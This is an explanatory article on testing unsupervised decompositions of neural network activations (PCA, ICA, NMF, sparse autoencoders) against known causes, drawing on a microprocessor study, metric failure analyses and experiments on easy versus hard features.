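# Checking unsupervised decompositions of neural network activations against known causes

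## What a decomposition finds and how it can be checked

An artificial neural network passes its input, such as a sentence or an image, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the network's *activation* for that input at that layer. A single number in the list often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers rewrite the list as a sum of patterns, hoping that each pattern will stand for something a person can name. Unsupervised decomposition methods find these patterns, called *components*, without any information about what they should mean. The common methods are principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA), non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

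A decomposition always returns components, even for noise, so a tidy-looking component is weak evidence about the network. Nobody has a list of the true causes of a large language model's activity to compare the components with, so researchers test the methods where such a list exists: in a machine that engineers designed, in artificial activations built from chosen directions, or in a network whose inputs have properties that the experimenter sets one at a time (*known causes*).

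### What the four methods optimise

Stack the activations for n inputs into a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit of the layer. Each of the four methods approximates X by a product ZD. The rows of D are directions in the space of activations, one per component. Z holds the amount of each component in each input. The activation for input i is then roughly

x_i ≈ z_i1·d_1 + z_i2·d_2 + … + z_im·d_m

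and the methods differ in what they demand of Z and D.

PCA first subtracts the average activation. Its first direction is the unit vector w that maximises the variance of Xw. Each later direction captures the most remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones, as Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. Keeping the first m directions also minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖X − ZD‖² for that number of components. But reconstruction error alone doesn't determine the directions. Ridgeway (2016) points out in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* that rotating the solution gives another that is equally valid. PCA picks one of these rotations by ordering the directions by variance, and it uses no other criterion.

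ICA looks for components whose values are statistically independent. One standard objective is to minimise their mutual information,

H(z_1) + … + H(z_m) − H(z_1, …, z_m)

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability; the difference is zero only when the components are independent. This is a stronger demand than PCA's. Zero correlation rules out a straight-line relation between two components, whereas independence, in Ridgeway's formulation, requires every power of one to be uncorrelated with every power of the other. For Gaussian (bell-curve) data the two demands coincide, and ICA then has nothing to work with beyond what PCA already uses. Classical ICA also expects as many sources as there are units, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider a poor fit for networks that may represent many more features than they have units.

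NMF minimises the same reconstruction error ‖X − ZD‖² but requires every entry of Z and D to be zero or positive. Components can then add but not cancel, so each tends to represent a part of the whole. Activations are often negative, so most work on networks uses a relaxed version, semi-NMF, which keeps the amounts in Z non-negative but lets the directions in D have negative entries.

A sparse autoencoder is itself a small network. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list z of mostly zero values, one for each *latent* (the name for a unit of the autoencoder), and its decoder rebuilds x from them. In its original form the training minimises the average of

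‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute latent values, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. There are usually several times as many latents as units. Researchers fix the length of each decoder direction at one, because otherwise training could shrink every latent value and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the latent values sparser. Newer designs such as Top-k drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latent values.

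All of these formulas are written in terms of X, Z and D, with no term for whatever produced X. They are connected to the causes only through assumptions. PCA will recover the causes if they are uncorrelated, act along perpendicular directions and differ in variance. ICA needs them to be independent and non-Gaussian, and a sparse autoencoder needs few of them to be active at a time. Dyer and Kording draw three data sets with identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and points that trace the outline of a dinosaur. The components are identical because PCA uses only the variances and correlations of the data, which are the same in all three.

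### Two causes sixty degrees apart

A small example shows how far a component can be from a cause even without noise. Suppose two independent causes, a and b, each with variance 1, act on a layer along unit directions u and v that are 60 degrees apart, so the activation is x = a·u + b·v. The directions overlap, since their dot product is cos 60° = 1/2.

The covariance matrix of x is uuᵀ + vvᵀ, and its eigenvectors are u + v and v − u, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The total variance is 2, so the first principal component explains 75% of it and the second 25%. Projecting x on each direction, scaled to length one, gives 0.87(a + b) for the first component and 0.5(b − a) for the second. The components are therefore the sum and difference of the causes, up to scaling, and each correlates equally with a and b, at 0.71 in absolute value.

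Each of the two causes contributes half of the variance, but someone who saw only the 75/25 split might conclude that the layer has one major factor and one minor one.

Choosing inputs in which a varies twice as widely raises the variance of a to 4 but leaves u, v and the network's weights unchanged. The first component is now within about 7 degrees of a's direction and explains 86% of the variance. Its values correlate at 0.96 with a and 0.29 with b. The second component's values correlate at 0.96 with b, although its direction is still 37 degrees away from b's, because PCA keeps it perpendicular to the first. An experimenter who had run only this second version could report a near-perfect match between components and causes, even though the match would be due entirely to the choice of inputs.

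ICA can do better here, depending on how a and b are distributed. If they are coin flips with values of plus or minus one, the activations fall on the four corners of a rhombus whose sides run along u and v. ICA returns the directions of the sides, whereas PCA returns those of the diagonals. But if a and b are Gaussian, a + b and b − a are just as independent of each other as a and b are, so ICA cannot distinguish the true pair from the other.

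### How components and causes can relate

Ideally, each component's values follow a single cause, and no other component follows that cause. A decomposition can fail to achieve this one-to-one relation in several ways, which require different remedies.

A component may merge several causes, as both principal components did at equal variance. Correlation between causes makes this more likely. In *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on artificial activations, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) link such correlation to the known tendency of sparse autoencoders to combine co-occurring features in one latent.

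The opposite case is one cause split over several components. A larger sparse autoencoder may split a latent for the word "bank" into one for investment banks and another for river banks, which is arguably an improvement. It may instead produce several detectors of the bare word, which add little. Splitting and merging can also occur together. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for "starts with S" that does not activate on the word "short", because a latent specific to "short" includes part of the general latent's direction. The general latent then works on most words and fails on scattered exceptions, so the fault is easy to overlook.

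A decomposition can also miss a cause. PCA users commonly keep only the first few components, so they lose any cause that changes the activations only slightly, whether or not the network relies on it. A component may also correspond to no cause at all. In the mixture of clouds that Dyer and Kording drew, PCA returns directions that belong to no particular cloud, and smoothness in time or space is enough to make PCA produce oscillating components. Distinguishing such components from those that follow a real cause the experimenter left off the list takes some care.

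Finally, a component may match a cause perfectly even though the network does not use that component. Activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Comparing components with causes cannot detect this, because the comparison does not extend past the layer where the activations were recorded.

### The steps of a check

A check that can tell these cases apart goes roughly as follows.

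1. Choose the causes and the values that each can take.
2. Build inputs that combine every value of each cause with every value of the others. This is a *factorial design*.
3. Run the network and record the activations at a chosen layer.
4. Decompose the activations without showing the method the labels.
5. Score how well the components match the causes.
6. Intervene on the matched components and measure what changes downstream.
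7. Repeat the analysis on a null control, that is, on data or a network that lacks the structure in question.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) followed most of this sequence with two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four labels, giving 48 possible combinations: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set 1,007. To test how correlated causes affect the result, they repeated some combinations, such as positive sentences about science, more often than others. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations and compared them with a randomly initialised one and with classifiers trained on the labels.

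The factorial design in step 2 is important because it makes the known causes independent, as ICA assumes. Ridgeway gives the example of images that show one of four shapes in one of four colours. If all 16 combinations are equally common, shape and colour are independent. Removing the red squares makes them dependent. Red images and squares then each make up a fifth of the remaining images, so under independence one image in 25 would be a red square, but there are none. One missing combination is a mild violation, but data collected from the world tend to have many, and they are seldom missing at random.

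### Causes that always vary together

In the extreme case, the causes always vary together. If b equals a in every input in the earlier example with two directions, the activation is a·(u + v). Any other pair of directions with the same sum would produce exactly the same activations, so no number of such inputs can show that u and v are the right pair. Mueller and colleagues make the same point for language: no method, with or without labels, can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, though in theory a couple of examples in which they differ may be enough.

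If a and b correlate at 0.9, with equal variances as before, the first principal component accounts for 98% of the variance. The second accounts for under 2% but holds all the information about how the two causes differ, which would be easy to lose in a noisy recording.

An experimenter can break some correlations by choosing other inputs, but others are part of the system. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an electric circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. If a thermostat makes temperature and current correlate, the experimenter can switch it off. But resistance depends on temperature by R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), and voltage obeys V = IR, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A component that follows V is correct, even though I and R determine V. A decomposition that returned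 just T and I would also be correct, at another level of description, and the activations give no basis for choosing between the two. The experimenter therefore has to decide before the check which quantities count as causes, and has to know which of them can change alone.

### Explained variance and the mean correlation coefficient

Two numbers turn up in most reports of such checks. *Explained variance* measures how much of the activations a reconstruction x̂ accounts for:

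R² = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (total variance of x)

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. For a single principal component, it is that component's eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which gives the 75% and 25% above. The same formula applies to a cause if x̂ is the best prediction of the activation from that cause alone. When causes are independent and act additively, as in the example, their individual fractions add up to the fraction they explain together.

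Explained variance measures how well a decomposition reconstructs the activations, regardless of which directions it uses. In the 60-degree example, any two directions that are not parallel explain 100% of the variance, including the true directions and the principal components. A better reconstruction also does not imply better components. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, and the design with the highest explained variance was poor at recovering the directions they had planted.

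The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) compares components with causes directly. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) credits it to Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016). One computes the correlation between every component and every cause, ignores the signs, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and averages over the pairs:

MCC = (1/K) · Σ |corr(z_j, c_k)|, summed over the K matched pairs

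K is the number of components or the number of causes, whichever is smaller. Where the true directions are known, researchers often use the cosine between directions instead of the correlation between values. Mueller and colleagues take the best component for each cause without pairing them one-to-one, so one component can match more than one cause. These versions have the same name but can give different scores. For the principal components in the example, the value-based version gives 0.71 at equal variances and 0.96 after the variance of a increases, while the direction-based version gives 0.68 and 0.90.

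Joshi and colleagues tested the score on representations they built by hand, so they knew the right answer and training errors could not affect the result. The score failed in four ways.

Correlated causes inflate the score. Two components fixed at a + b and a + 2b are always mixtures of the causes a and b, but they score 0.80 when the causes are independent and 0.98 when the causes correlate at 0.9. Joshi and colleagues prove that for mixtures of this kind, the score approaches 1 as the causes become perfectly correlated.

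The score also doesn't penalize missing causes. It averages only over matched pairs, so a representation that recovered one of ten causes exactly and dropped the other nine still scored 1.0. An R² for predicting all the causes from the components does penalize omissions, and with independent causes it fell in proportion to the number dropped.

When a cause is split across several components, the MCC is instead too low. Joshi and colleagues encoded each cause in a group of components that determine it only together, as the sine and cosine of an angle do. The MCC was about 0.85 with twice as many components as causes and about 0.65 with ten times as many, although the components still determined every cause completely.

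The last failure comes from small samples. With many components and few inputs, some component will correlate with any given cause by chance, and the matching procedure selects those chance correlations. Pure noise scored 0.83 in a setting with half as many components as samples. Joshi and colleagues call the MCC unreliable once the ratio of components to samples reaches about 0.1. A language model with 4,096 units and 300 inputs has a ratio of about 14, yet their approximate formula for the chance level, √(2·ln m / n) for m components and n samples, gives only about 0.24. The ratio is therefore a rough guide, and it is safer to measure how noise scores under the same procedure at the same sample size.

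### Probes, interventions and null controls

A low score can mean either that the decomposition missed the cause or that the activations never contained it. To find out which, researchers can train a *linear probe*, a linear classifier or regression that learns from labels to predict a known cause from the activations. If the probe succeeds where no component matches, the activations contained the information and the decomposition lost it or spread it across components. A probe with enough freedom can also learn meaningless patterns, so Barez and colleagues recommend the control task of Hewitt and Liang (2019), in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones.

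A successful probe still only shows that the information is present, and the same goes for a high MCC. To find out whether the network uses it one has to change something. In an *intervention* the experimenter replaces part of an activation, lets the rest of the computation run on as usual, and records the difference in some measure M of the output:

effect = M(original run) − M(run with the replaced activation)

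Experimenters can test a component's label by replacing the component's value with zero, an average, or its value on another input. If the label is right, removing the component should remove the corresponding behaviour (necessity), activating it alone should produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and neither change should affect much else (specificity). A component that fails the necessity test may still be correctly labelled, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere and keep working without the deleted copy.

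Specificity can also be hard to interpret, because intervening on a correct component can still affect other causes. Suppose someone has found the true direction u in the 60-degree example and deletes everything along it. This removes a entirely, but it also removes the part of b's direction that overlaps with u, so a later layer that reads along v receives b at three quarters of its former strength.

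Such side effects occur in practice. Mueller and colleagues found that most of the latents they examined predicted only one concept, so they expected that steering a latent, by setting it to five times its highest recorded value, would change only that concept. Steering often changed several others too, which the correlational scores had not indicated. The researchers had expected a different problem, because each concept was spread over many latents (a probe typically needed about ten before its accuracy levelled off).

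A result is meaningful only if it exceeds the score of the null control, which can be high for the MCC. In the example with two independent causes, any two uncorrelated components that together span the plane have an MCC of at least 0.71, measured on values. The principal components get this minimum score at equal variance. A randomly rotated pair scores 0.90 on average, so the 0.96 from the second set of inputs is a modest result.

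The choice of control depends on what is in doubt. Replacing the components with noise gives a baseline for the score, and random labels give a baseline for a probe. A randomly initialised autoencoder shows how much of a match arises without training the decomposition. If the doubt is about the network itself, the control is a randomly initialised network. Sutter and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that a sufficiently complex mapping can align even a random network with any causal model.

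## A microprocessor whose every signal is known

Engineers designed the MOS 6502 processor, so they know what each of its parts does. It or a close variant ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's video game console. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of this chip the way neuroscientists study a brain. They recorded its activity, disabled parts of it and decomposed the recordings with NMF. Some components closely followed known signals, but Jonas and Kording concluded that they had learned little about how the chip computes.

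### Why a chip is a fair test

Scientists don't know how even a fruit fly's brain turns what the fly sees into behaviour. Jonas points out in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that this makes it very hard to test methods for analysing brain data, because nobody can check the answers. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already imagined neuroscientists studying a computer instead. One of them collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that those that display no picture have damaged video cards, but still doesn't know how a computer works.

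Jonas and Kording could run such an experiment because an earlier project, Visual6502, had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of 3,510 transistors. A simulator based on this wiring gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment. The two ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it for ten seconds each.

The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction switches on other parts, such as a circuit that adds the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). The adding circuit consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of a few transistors each. Anyone who has studied computer architecture would recognise a good description of this system. The chip should also be easier to analyse than a brain, since it has one type of transistor,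 it behaves identically every time, and the experimenter can record or change anything in it. Noisy or missing data therefore can't explain a method's failure here.

Methods simpler than NMF gave misleading answers. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and found 186 whose loss prevented exactly one game from drawing its first frame. Each of these does something generic, such as contributing to an addition, though a neuroscientist might be tempted to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, even though they did not directly help set it.

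### Six components and 25 signals

Jonas and Kording decomposed the states of all 3,510 transistors over the first 100,000 time steps of each game, or 351 million numbers per game. They used NMF to approximate these numbers with six components, each with a time course and a weight for every transistor. Together, the six components contain only about 620,000 numbers. They then correlated each time course with 25 internal signals whose purpose they knew.

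On Space Invaders, they found three strong matches. Two were with the processor's two-phase clock, a pair of alternating pulses that keep its parts in step. One component followed the signal CLK0, and another followed CLK1OUT, which runs half a cycle out of phase. A third matched the read-write signal, which indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. NMF had found all three patterns from transistor activity alone.

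These matches are probably real, but the procedure made them easy to find. Jonas and Kording chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. Comparing six components with 25 signals gives 150 correlations, and they displayed the particularly interpretable ones. They describe no null control for this step. A chip running random instructions might be a suitable control. Its transistors would still switch in time with the clock, so clock components would probably appear even with no game running.

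At least 19 of the 25 known signals also had no component of their own, because six components can pair with at most six signals. The MCC would not show that these signals were unmatched.

### Tracking a signal and explaining a computation

The clock ticks the same way whether the chip is adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. The read-write signal shows whether the chip is writing to memory, but not what it is writing or why. Someone who knew both signals perfectly could not predict the next instruction or locate the adder. Neuroscientists often take such a match as a sign that the brain "cares about" the variable, but Jonas and Kording consider this inference unsafe.

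The chip study supports the claim that a component tracks a signal, which is a claim about correlation. Showing that the system's computation depends on the component requires an intervention, because that claim is about what would happen if the component changed. Jonas and Kording did not intervene on their components. If they had, the clock would have passed any test of necessity, since stopping it stops every game, but this doesn't explain how the chip runs Space Invaders. The same is true of 1,560 single transistors, each of which stops every game when disabled.

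Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore ask for evidence on three matters: whether information is present, whether the system uses it, and what role a component plays in using it. Information can be present without being used. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Evidence that a component is used may also fail to show its role. Suddenly silencing one song region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, whereas permanent damage to the region causes only temporary problems. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does.

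A claim about a component's role should lead to specific predictions. If a circuit is an adder, flipping the third binary digit of one input should change the sum by exactly four, barring overflow. The same flip should make no difference while the chip runs an instruction that doesn't use the adder. Knowing that a component follows the clock doesn't lead to such predictions.

Jonas and Kording give several reasons why the decomposition fell short. One is the narrow range of behaviour they simulated, which covered only the start-up of three games with nobody playing. Many of the chip's functions were therefore never used, and a decomposition cannot find a cause that stays constant.

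NMF is also a linear method, while logic gates are nonlinear. A one-bit adder outputs a sum digit of 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The two inputs together determine the sum digit completely, but if they are independent and equally often 0 and 1, it is uncorrelated with each input and with any weighted sum of them. A method that fits weighted sums will miss this relation however much data it gets.

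Finally, the chip is a hierarchy of transistors, gates, adders and larger modules, while NMF returns a flat list of patterns. NMF also minimises the total error over all transistors, so it favours patterns that many transistors share over the workings of a small circuit. Jonas and Kording think that cleaner experiments would have helped, such as ones that controlled exactly which code the chip was executing. They think better theory would have helped too, because just knowing that processors contain adders would have let them search for one.

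### Structure in the data that a network does not use

The chip at least depends on its clock, but in a trained network, a component may reflect a pattern that is in the activations only because it was in the inputs. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discusses this problem and distinguishes *features of the activations*, which describe the activations compactly, from *features of the model*, which the network's own computations use. It argues that methods that decompose one layer in isolation are likely to find features of the activations.

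Their first example is a network that takes two numbers, x and y, and computes a function f(x, y). In the data, every point (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. Suppose the curve is a circle and the function is x + 2y. A single angle then determines both numbers, and a sparse autoencoder might devote one latent to each short arc of the circle. Those latents would describe the activations well and be easy to label. But the network only adds x to twice y, and would do the same for points off the circle.

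Another example has four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers use colour and shape separately. But a sparse autoencoder with four latents will learn one latent per combination, because each object then activates only one latent instead of two. The activations it is trained on don't show whether later layers use the combinations or the separate properties.

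A common suggestion among the post's many replies was to intervene on a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. The Apollo researchers agreed that this gives some evidence, but asked how the test would distinguish a true feature of the model from a similar one.

The circle shows that their worry is justified. If an experimenter moves the activation from one arc to another, the output changes to x + 2y at the new point, just as it would if the network computed with the angle. To expose the error, the experimenter has to take x from one input and y from another. This usually gives a point off the circle, which corresponds to no angle, yet the network still returns x + 2y. An intervention that stays within the patterns of the data can therefore confirm a wrong account.

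Interventions can mislead in other ways too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that replacing the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace (a set of directions) can change behaviour as intended and still give a false impression of how the model works.

Other commenters proposed using information from later layers. In one of the post's examples, a layer of ten units approximates x², and the output is a weighted sum, w·a, of the ten activations a. Only the direction w matters to the output, but it can't be identified from the activations. One commenter recovered it by applying PCA to gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations. This works because the gradient of w·a with respect to a is w. The Apollo researchers saw no conflict with their argument, which concerned methods that use only the activations.

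Another commenter questioned how much the problem matters, since it is useful to know that a model represents red squares even if its later layers treat red and square separately. The researchers replied that the same argument would apply to the layer's raw units, which also contain all the information. The commenter answered that raw units are much harder to read. That is a good answer for someone who wants a readable list of what a layer contains, but it doesn't help to explain the computation.

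The researchers accept that their argument is not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be". Their examples are constructed, so they don't show how common the problem is in real networks. But the researchers report that the features their sparse autoencoders find depend heavily on the data set used for training, as one would expect if many of the features were properties of the data.

### The chip as a stand-in for brains and trained networks

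The most obvious objection to the chip study is that brains differ from processors. Neurons are noisy, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Brains are far more parallel and can often work around damage. They evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Jonas and Kording acknowledge these differences and advise caution in generalising from the chip to brains. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, and that brains share some of the features that caused trouble. Brains also have modules that can switch their inputs and outputs, rhythms that may act as clocks, and a few connections that matter more than the bulk of the activity.

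This answer works well for noise and missing data, but less well for redundancy. NMF and PCA extract patterns that many units share, so they are better suited to a system that spreads each variable over many units than to a chip that keeps a digit in a few transistors. Part of the failure may come from this mismatch. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) nonetheless extends the lesson to AI models and describes both linear probes and activation patching as correlation maps. That is wrong for activation patching, which is an intervention because it replaces activations during a run.

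Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trained networks as a better test bed than the chip. Their units take weighted sums of many inputs, roughly as neurons do, and an experimenter can still record and change everything. Lindsay and Bau developed the proposal in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023). Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task. An analyst who knows the answer may steer the method towards it and then credit the method with finding it. The chip study may have this problem, because Jonas and Kording knew what an interpretable result would look like when they chose six components.

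Lindsay requires an analysis to suggest an experiment that confirms its result, rather than to match a known answer. She grades outcomes on four levels: no interpretable result, a result that gives some intuition but is too vague to act on, a result that suggests a specific experiment, and a result that the experiment confirms. The clock components would probably reach the second level at most.

She illustrates the procedure with a network that classifies handwritten digits in images with different kinds of noise. The method is demixed PCA, which, unlike ordinary PCA, uses labels to separate the variance due to each known property. If it finds components that carry only the image noise, the experimenter rebuilds the activations without them and checks whether the network classifies digits better. An improvement would support the analysis, but not conclusively, as the circle example shows.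 A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because removing the components changes nothing if later layers already don't use them.

Studies of artificial networks have already cast doubt on some of neuroscience's assumptions and methods. Lindsay cites several in which units that respond selectively to one kind of input mattered much less for performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and strong selectivity sometimes accompanied worse performance. In another study, a popular method of comparing two systems by the similarities among their responses reflected properties unrelated to what the networks computed.

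Researchers can also build a known answer into a transformer by compiling an algorithm directly into its weights. But these weights are so unlike those of trained models that *InterpBench* (2024) calls such networks a threat to the validity of any test that relies on them. The benchmark instead consists of transformers trained to implement a chosen circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary models.

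## Networks trained to compute an easy and a hard feature

A decomposition of an ordinary trained network can also be checked against a known answer if the experimenter chooses which properties of the input the network must output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two unrelated properties of the same input, one easy to compute and one hard. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for most of the variance that the two explained. A plot of only the first two principal components would have shown almost no trace of the hard property.

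### One copied input and the parity of four others

The network is a multilayer perceptron, in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. It has four hidden layers, the last with 64 units, and two outputs. Its input is a list of 32 binary digits (the paper's appendix gives 64). If A, W, X, Y and Z are the digits that matter, the two features are

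easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

so the hard feature is 1 when an odd number of its four digits are 1. The other digits are random, and the network has to learn to ignore them. In the main runs Lampinen and colleagues copied A into four input positions, so that each feature involved four inputs. Using a single copy changed little.

The hard feature is difficult for the same reason as the sum digit of the microprocessor's one-bit adder. Knowing three of the four digits gives no information about the hard feature, so the network must combine all four. The easy feature needs no computation. A linear classifier can read it from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so finding it in that layer of a trained network is no evidence that training put it there.

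The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, and by the end it made no errors on held-out inputs for either. The two features are independent, each equals 1 half the time, and each determines one output through a linear readout from the same 64 units. They therefore have the same role once the network has computed them, so any difference in how strongly the layer represents them must have another cause.

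### Over 50% of the variance against about 5%

Lampinen and colleagues measured how strongly the layer represents a feature using a linear regression that predicts the 64 activations from the feature's value. They fitted the regression on one set of inputs and computed its explained variance, R², on another. For a binary feature, the prediction is the average activation over all inputs with that value. If the feature equals 1 half the time and δ is the difference between the averages for 0 and 1, then R² is ‖δ‖²/4 divided by the total variance. Features whose averages are farther apart therefore explain more variance.

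*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up addressed mainly to neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only around 5%. A tenfold difference in variance corresponds to a factor of √10 in distance, so the two averages for the hard feature are roughly a third as far apart as those for the easy one.

A feature can have so little variance and still produce perfect outputs because the last layer can multiply a weak signal by large weights. For each output, the network computes w·φ + c, where φ is the layer's activation, and checks whether the result is positive. The output is correct as long as the two groups of activations fall on the correct sides of that threshold.

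Looking at single units would not have avoided the problem, because most units respond to the easy feature, and even those that carry information about the hard feature tend to vary more with the easy one.

### What PCA shows

A plot of the activations on the first two principal components shows two well-separated clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Each cluster contains a mix of both values of the hard feature. A reader of this plot could reasonably conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

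Lampinen and colleagues also rebuilt the activations from only the top few components and passed them to the output layer. With two components, the easy output was perfect, but the hard output stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, the easy output failed after fewer removals than the hard one.

Each additional easy feature pushed the hard feature down by one component, so it separated along the third component with one easy feature and along the sixth with four. Real networks presumably compute hundreds of features or more, so a complex one could end up very far down the list. t-SNE, a nonlinear plotting method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, showed the hard feature more clearly when there was one easy feature, but with four, the clusters were hard to interpret without labels.

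PCA does its own task correctly here, and anyone who looks at enough components and knows what to look for can find the hard feature. The error is to assume that a direction with little variance has little effect. In the earlier example with two directions, the experimenter changed which cause came first by choosing different inputs. Here both features vary equally in the inputs, but the trained network amplifies one more than the other.

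### Flipping each output separately

To test whether the 5% was an unused by-product, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference vector δ for each feature and added or subtracted multiples of it from every test activation. Moving along the easy feature's δ flipped the easy output for every input and left the hard output unchanged. Moving along the hard feature's δ flipped the hard output and disturbed the easy output only when the change was very large.

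The low-variance direction therefore completely controls one of the network's two outputs. Flipping the hard output also takes a smaller push than flipping the easy one, as expected from the shorter δ.

The researchers could run this experiment because they already knew that the hard feature existed. But people usually choose what to intervene on by first running a regression, a clustering or PCA, which means they never intervene on features that those methods miss. A successful intervention also doesn't rule out other mechanisms. A strong push along one direction can overwhelm a weaker signal that normally contributes to the same output, a problem called *causal preemption*.

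### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

One reason is the order in which the network learns the features. Training it on the hard feature first and adding the easy one later narrowed the gap, though the easy feature still dominated. Under ordinary training, the easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while accuracy on the hard feature was improving. Learning the hard feature somehow increases the easy feature's variance.

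The other main reason is that a nonlinear feature can be encoded in several ways that are not equivalent. The simplest case is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two digits X and Y is 1. A network can compute it with two intermediate units in at least two ways:

| X | Y | Units "at least one" and "not both" | Units "only X" and "only Y" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
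| 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first pair of units gives the same values for the two inputs where XOR is 1, and the second pair gives the same values for the two inputs where XOR is 0. Each pair loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no function, linear or nonlinear, can convert one encoding into the other.

If all four inputs are equally common, XOR explains only a third of the variance in either encoding, even though both encodings determine XOR exactly. The first principal component explains the other two thirds. It separates "both off" from "both on" in the first encoding, and "only X" from "only Y" in the second. PCA would therefore rank XOR, the feature the network was built to compute, second, behind a by-product of how the network computes it.

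Lampinen and colleagues allowed for such leftovers in their own networks by regressing on input patterns instead of on the hard feature alone. The four digits W, X, Y and Z have 16 possible patterns, and each pattern got its own indicator variable. Any function of the four digits is a weighted sum of these indicators, so the regression captures every encoding that involves only those digits. This change alone still left a large gap between the easy and hard features. Training the hard feature first as well removed the gap, and in some cases the hard feature's patterns explained slightly more than the easy feature did. But this correction requires knowing in advance which inputs matter, which nobody knows for a language model or a brain.

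How common a feature is also affects how much variance it explains. In networks trained on two easy and two hard features, the ones present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks computed all four perfectly. The researchers point out that common features effectively receive more training. But part of the difference would appear even if the network represented both features identically, because a feature present in a fraction p of inputs explains variance p(1 − p)‖δ‖², which is only 36% as much at 10% as at 50%.

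Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to read a string of letters and report eight features of it one after another, in an order that varied between runs. Features reported earlier generally explained more of the variance just before the output layer, but the order made little difference in the encoder, the part that reads the input. With English sentences from a small grammar, a noun's identity explained far more of the variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity has many more possible values.

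### Cases where the difference shrinks or reverses

One exception to the easy feature's dominance involves dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. With the training algorithm Adam, moderate dropout left the hard feature slightly ahead once training had fully converged, although the easy feature still dominated earlier in training, even when the network already computed the hard one well. With two other algorithms, SGD and AdaGrad, the easy feature stayed ahead at every dropout rate at which the network learned. Transformers trained on letter sequences also showed no reversal.

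A second exception comes from vision. Lampinen and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks and ResNets, which have shortcut connections that skip layers, to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image. Both kinds of network learned colour first and shape last, but the plain networks represented colour most strongly, while the ResNets represented shape most strongly. When the image also contained two objects that the network had to ignore, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

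In the transformers that classified strings of nested brackets, the encoder's activations varied most with how deeply the brackets were nested, a structural feature, but the activations just before the output varied most with the type of the first bracket, the simplest feature.

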